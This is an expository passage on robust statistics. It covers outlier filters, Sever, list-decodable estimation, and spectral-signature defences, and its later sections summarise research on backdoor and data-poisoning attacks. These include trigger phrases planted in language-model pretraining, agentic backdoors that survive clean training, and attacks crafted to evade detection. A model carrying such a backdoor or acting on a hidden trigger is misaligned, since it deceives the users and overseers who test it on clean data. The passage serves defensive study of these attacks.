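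The filter's error was almost the same as the clean average's in every dimension. The plain average, simple pruning, the geometric median and RANSAC (which fits many small random subsets and keeps the best fit) all got worse as the dimension rose. The method of Lai, Rao and Vempala was much more accurate than these four, but less accurate than the filter.

In the covariance experiments, memory limits restricted the group to 10 to 100 dimensions and 0.5d/ε² samples, with ε = 0.05. In the higher dimensions, the filter's error exceeded the error on clean data by about 10⁻⁴, compared with 0.1 to 2 for the method of Lai and colleagues. Sampling error alone is about 0.7 in 100 dimensions, so the filter added almost nothing. It used 20,000 samples at that dimension, while the theorem's sample size of d²/ε² is 4 million before constants.

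These near-zero figures depend on the attacks used. The group looked for outliers that were hard to spot individually and gave the tested algorithms trouble, but it drew them from fixed distributions. At ε = 0.1, an adversary that chooses which clean points to delete can force an error of 0.25 on any method.

The group also tried the filter on real genetic data. In 2008, John Novembre and colleagues had analysed the DNA of 1,387 Europeans and plotted each person along the two directions of greatest variation, producing a plot that resembled a map of Europe. Diakonikolas and colleagues took a 20-dimensional version of the data, rotated it at random and added artificial outliers. Pruning and several other robust methods produced a distorted picture, while the covariance filter largely recovered the map. Lai and colleagues' method also did, with somewhat more stretching. The comparison is by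 eye because the true covariance is unknown.

### Small groups that look like errors

The filter removed most of the artificial points from the genetic data, but it also removed data from real people, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Diakonikolas and colleagues attribute this to a lack of samples from those regions. They argue that any robust algorithm would flag the dataset's only four people from Turkey as outliers among mostly Western Europeans.

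A simple calculation supports only part of that explanation. Suppose a minority has the same spread as the majority but is centred four standard deviations away in one direction. Under the covariance filter's assumptions, once the data are rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, their squares should have a variance of 2. A minority of 0.3%, which was Turkey's share, raises the actual variance of the squares to 2.7, and a minority of 5% raises it to 4.8. It returns to 2 only when the minority reaches 21% of the data.

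Collecting more samples from Turkey would therefore have made the group look more suspicious until it made up about a fifth of the dataset. Distance from the majority also matters, since an equally small group near the centre of the map would be safe from removal. The group looks suspicious in this calculation even though the data contain no errors, so the filter's test cannot distinguish a genuine minority from a cluster of bad records, and someone has to inspect the removed points to tell.

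### Few samples and real embeddings

The 2017 mean tests used 1,000 samples per dimension. Anderson and Phillips studied data with about as many dimensions as samples, or more. The table gives their results, averaged over five runs, on 500-dimensional Gaussian data with identity covariance and 10% corruption.

| Estimator | Error, 500 samples | Error, 200 samples | Seconds, 500 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
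| Plain average | 2.47 | 2.74 | under 0.001 |
| Filter, original threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 | 0.48 |
| Filter, new threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 | 0.20 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, original threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 | 2.70 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, new threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 | 0.71 |
| Lai and colleagues | 1.14 | 1.76 | 0.81 |

With the original threshold, the filter stops when the top eigenvalue is below 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), or 1.69 here. But 500 clean samples in 500 dimensions have a top eigenvalue of about 4 by chance, so the filter keeps removing points until hardly any are left. Quantum entropy scoring failed in the same way. Its inventors had not published a numerical threshold, so Anderson and Phillips gave it the same one. Raising the threshold to (1 + √(d/n) + 10/√n)², about 6 in this case, fixes both methods. Their error is then close to that of the clean points' average, which is about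 1.05 with 500 samples and 1.67 with 200.

Anderson and Phillips then turned to embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent a word or an image. They generated 400 sentences that use "field" to mean farmland and 400 that use it to mean a branch of study. Four language models converted each use of the word into embeddings of 384 to 768 numbers. The task was to estimate the average farmland embedding from 400 samples, up to 45% of which came from the other meaning.

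Quantum entropy scoring nearly matched the clean average on all four models, but only with an extra rule that stopped it after removing twice the expected fraction of outliers. Without that rule, it did worse than the plain average. The filter failed badly on all four models even with the new threshold, and the extra rule hardly helped. The filter was also worse than the plain average when every sentence had the same meaning. In a similar test with pictures of cats and dogs, it did not clearly beat the plain average even when samples far outnumbered dimensions, so a shortage of data cannot fully explain its poor results.

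Anderson and Phillips blame the filter's need to know the covariance. They had rescaled the embeddings by a single factor, which corrects the average variance but leaves large differences between directions. Their synthetic tests fit this explanation. The filter did well on heavy-tailed, Laplace and Poisson data, all of which had equal variance in every direction. It did worse at higher levels of corruption when the clean data consisted of three equal clusters in a line, possibly because it discarded a whole cluster.

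They did not try robustly estimating the covariance and whitening the embeddings first. Each word's embedding has d = 768 numbers, so estimating the covariance robustly would take on the order of d², or about 590,000, samples, and they had 400.

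## Training models on untrusted data

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its average error on the training examples is low. The loss measures the error on one example, and its gradient is a vector that gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent repeatedly averages the gradients of many examples and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, so anyone who can shift that average can influence the model's final parameters.

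Suppose 10 of 1,000 training examples are outliers, and each has a gradient of 100 along the same direction. Training stops where the gradients add up to zero, so the gradients of the other 990 examples must average about −1 along that direction. The model therefore fits the clean data worse than it could. Preventing this is a mean estimation problem in which the gradients are the data points and the dimension d is the number of parameters.

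### Filtering gradients with Sever

The obvious remedy is to run the filter on the gradients at every training step. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Sever*, observed that few of these runs remove any points and that each costs more than an ordinary training step. Li wrote the paper with four of the 2016 co-authors and Jacob Steinhardt. Their method filters only after training has finished:

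1. Train the model in the usual way on the current examples.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the trained parameters and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most. This is the top singular vector of the table that has one gradient per row, or equivalently the top eigenvector of the gradients' covariance matrix.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
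5. If the scores are small enough, stop and return the model. Otherwise remove the examples above a random cutoff, chosen as in the filter for bounded covariance, and go back to step 1.

In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler rule that removes a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples in each of a fixed number of rounds.

With probability at least 9/10, Sever returns an approximate critical point of the average loss over the true, uncorrupted distribution. At such a point, no small change to the parameters lowers the loss at a rate above order σ√ε plus the training procedure's own imprecision, where σ² bounds the variance of the clean gradients in every direction. This error has the same form as the filter's error under bounded covariance, and neither includes the dimension d. If the loss is convex, and so has no local minima worse than the global one, the returned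 parameters also come close to the lowest achievable loss.

The theorem requires that, at every permitted parameter setting, the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction and their average lie within σ√ε of the true average gradient. For some linear models, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that enough well-behaved data satisfies such conditions. For a deep network, a user would have to verify them across an enormous space of parameter settings without knowing which examples are clean. The general result also needs a sample size that grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and large networks often have more parameters than training examples. Even if the conditions hold, a critical point of a network's loss need not be a good model.

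### Tests on drug and spam data

The experiments used linear models. One task was to predict how strongly chemical compounds affect a protein, with 3,084 training examples in 410 dimensions. The paper's theorem for linear regression requires on the order of d⁵/ε² samples, or about 10¹⁵ here at ε = 0.1, so it does not cover this test. The group added outliers tuned to evade five simpler defences, such as removing the examples with the largest loss.

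With 10% corruption, Sever had a mean squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other methods and 1.23 on uncorrupted data. Most of the simpler defences did worse than no defence because they mainly discarded good data, which gave the outliers more influence. Sever's error remained fairly small when the group instead tuned the outliers against it.

The other task was to detect spam among emails from the energy company Enron, with 4,137 training emails in 5,116 dimensions. Without corruption, the test error was 3%. With 1% corruption, or a few dozen bad emails, Sever misclassified 7.3% of test emails under the worst attack the group tried (the abstract gives 7.4%). The other methods' errors ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%.

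At 3% corruption, Sever's worst error rose to 13.5%. Some outliers had escaped detection because the trained model classified them correctly, which gave them a gradient of zero. Sever could detect them only after removing other outliers and retraining the model. A third round of removal reduced the error on the six most damaging attacks to at most 7.4%.

### When most of the data are bad

Sever and the filter both require most of the data to be clean, since otherwise the outliers could pass for the real data. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) showed in *Learning from Untrusted Data* that even without a clean majority, an algorithm can produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth.

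If a fraction α of the data is clean, the list's length is at most a fixed power of 1/α, and its best candidate for the mean has an error of order σ/√α, up to logarithmic factors. When α = 0.1, the data could consist of ten similar clusters, any of which might be the real one, so the list needs about ten entries. The method works because outliers that resemble the clean data can do only limited harm, while those that would shift the estimate far in some direction look different enough to form a separate cluster.

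Choosing from the list requires outside information, and Charikar and colleagues propose using a small set of hand-checked examples. About log m examples are enough to choose among m candidates. Their approach applies to mean estimation and to any training problem with a convex loss, but the Sever group points out that it requires solving a very large optimisation problem and loses accuracy even when there are no outliers. In 2021, Li and four co-authors found a much faster method for mean estimation, with a running time close to that of finding the data's main directions of variance.

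For Gaussian data with identity covariance, even the best candidate on the list can have an error of at least order √log(1/α) unless the list grows faster than any power of 1/α. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), by Chen, Compton and colleagues including Li and Kane, proves that a list of about exp(log²(1/α)/η²) candidates, up to a constant factor in the exponent, is necessary and sufficient for an error of η, regardless of the dimension.

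Ignoring that constant, a list for α = 0.25 and η = 0.5 has about 2,200 entries. About 30 trusted points would be enough to choose among them in any dimension, whereas estimating the mean from trusted points alone would take about 1,600 in 400 dimensions. But the list grows very quickly as η shrinks. At η = 0.01, an example Chen and colleagues use to motivate the problem, the same formula gives more than 10⁸⁰⁰⁰ entries. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time for any fixed α and η, but it is far too slow to use at that accuracy.

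### Finding backdoors with spectral signatures

The attacks described so far make a model worse on ordinary inputs. A backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour intact but adds a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, so testing the model on clean data does not reveal it.

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Mądry looked for the training examples responsible for a backdoor. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label of CIFAR-10, a set of small images with 5,000 training examples for each of ten labels. The variance test failed on the raw pixels because ordinary images vary too much. They then applied it to the network's internal representations, the lists of numbers that its later layers compute for each image. A network that relies on the trigger to choose a label has to represent the trigger strongly, which pushes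 the poisoned images away from the rest.

The procedure trains a network on all the data and collects the representations of the images under each label. Within each label, it finds the top eigenvector and scores the images as Sever scores gradients. It then removes the highest-scoring images, one and a half times as many as the suspected number of poisoned ones, and retrains the network from scratch. Because the defender does not know which label is affected, the procedure removes the same number of images from every label. If 250 images are suspected of being poisoned, it removes 375 per label and 3,750 in total, of which at most 250 are poisoned.

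In nine of the 16 main experiments, the procedure removed every poisoned image. In the worst case, 57 of 250 remained, but the retrained network misclassified only 2% of images containing the trigger. That rate was 74% before removal and 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92% to 93% throughout. The procedure also worked when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single label to make the clean images more varied.

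Their theory guarantees that clean and poisoned images can be separated if their average representations are at least √(6/ε) standard deviations apart, where ε is the fraction of the label's images that are poisoned. That is 7.7 standard deviations at ε = 0.1 and 24 at ε = 0.01. For two of the attacks, the scores still clearly separated the two groups even though the published statistics imply a gap of only about four to six standard deviations, assuming 500 poisoned images.

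Later attacks removed much of this gap. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test in which the defence was told which label to examine. It was given 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and could discard 135. For most pairs of labels it found no poisoned images, although discarding at random would have caught about 17. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every defence must rely on some assumption about the data or the attack. Outlier tests on representations work against many attacks, but an attacker who expects them can choose examples that don't stand out.

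Some defences responded by using more methods from robust statistics. One of them, SPECTRE, robustly estimates the covariance of the clean representations and rescales them to have equal variance in every direction before looking for outliers. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) explains why both the robust estimate and the rescaling matter. Without rescaling, the test may pick a direction in which clean data naturally vary, and removing points along it can increase the poisoned share. Rescaling with the ordinary covariance matrix also fails, because the outliers inflate that matrix in their own direction and the rescaling then removes the excess variance that would reveal them. SPECTRE's results still depend on the data. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), it detected poisoned examples in some cases involving photographs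 of house numbers but could not separate them on CIFAR-10.

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested the method on language models that summarise computer code, using three kinds of trigger at three poisoning rates. Better settings lowered the attack's success rate in five of the nine cases according to their table, or six according to their text. The largest drop was from 100% to 4%, but in another case even the best settings left the success rate at 99%. They picked the best settings after seeing the results. At a 1% poisoning rate, examining ten or more directions worked far better than examining one to three, while at higher rates fewer directions worked slightly better.

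Le and colleagues poisoned 1% of the data for Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model, and used settings suited to that rate. After filtering, more than 99.9% of the remaining data was clean, but the three attacks still succeeded 12.5%, 50% and 100% of the time.

### Poisoned language models

Language models are first pretrained to predict tokens (words or parts of words) in vast amounts of text, much of it from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how much of that text an attacker would need to control to plant a behaviour in a model. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

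At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, while 100 were not. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the effect. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether such a backdoor survives post-training, the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a separate experiment with another planted behaviour, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

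In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether backdoors planted during pretraining survive later training on clean data. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. With 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent carried out the planted action at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts with one type of trigger and on about 10% with another. Success rose with model size. General benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning, as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

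These headline results came from poisoning 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as the 250 documents in the 2025 study contained. But Hu and colleagues also tried 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the 2025 study. At that rate, the largest model took the planted action much less often but did not stop entirely.

### What a bound on the average leaves out

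Robust statistics limits how far outliers can shift an average, but a backdoor can work with almost no shift. Suppose the trigger occurs in one genuine input in a billion. Failing on all of those inputs raises a model's average loss by at most a billionth of the largest possible loss. Parameters that contain a backdoor can therefore be a very good approximate critical point of the clean loss, and Sever could return them without violating its theorem.

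Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how poisoning harms average performance, explicitly excluding backdoors. They prove that if the training loss depends smoothly on the poisoned share ε, the harm to clean performance near the optimum generally grows as ε². Under that rule, poisoning 0.00016% of the data would do about 40 million times less average harm than poisoning 1%. Their pretraining runs followed a power law with a different, non-integer exponent, so the exact ratio does not carry over to real models. Still, a low poisoning rate can be enough to plant a backdoor while doing almost no harm on average.

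The variance test is also weak at such rates. If a fraction ε of the examples are outliers *k* standard deviations from the average, they add about ε*k*² to a variance of 1. That fraction is 0.0000016 for the 13-billion-parameter model if each token counts as an example. Poisoned gradients 100 standard deviations from the average would then raise the variance by less than 2% and move the average by 0.00016 standard deviations, both too small for the test to flag.

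Such a small push can probably matter because σ measures variation in the direction where clean gradients vary most. A large network may have other directions in which clean examples hardly push at all, so they wouldn't counteract a small but consistent push from the poisoned ones. Detection is even harder because Sever examines gradients after training. By then, a network that has learned the backdoor already fits the poisoned examples, so their gradients are near zero, like those of the hidden outliers in the spam test. Tran and colleagues tried Sever and related methods on their image backdoors but could not reliably find the poisoned examples.

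Their success with spectral signatures supports one reply to this argument, which is that the same variance test may work if the defender applies it to the right features. Learned representations can separate poisoned examples from clean ones even when their pixels or gradients look ordinary, and robust rescaling can expose a direction in which clean data barely vary. The defender also has an advantage because, as Souly and colleagues note, attackers must choose their poisoned samples before the defender inspects the dataset and the trained model.

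But the evidence for this reply comes from much higher poisoning rates. In the image experiments, the affected label had at least one poisoned image for every 20 clean ones, and the code experiments started at a poisoning rate of 1%. At a rate of 0.00016%, Tran and colleagues' theorem requires a separation of about 1,900 standard deviations. Pretraining text also has no labels to divide it into small groups. For 250 poisoned documents to make up 5% of a group, a defender would have to gather them into a set of only 5,000 documents without knowing the trigger.
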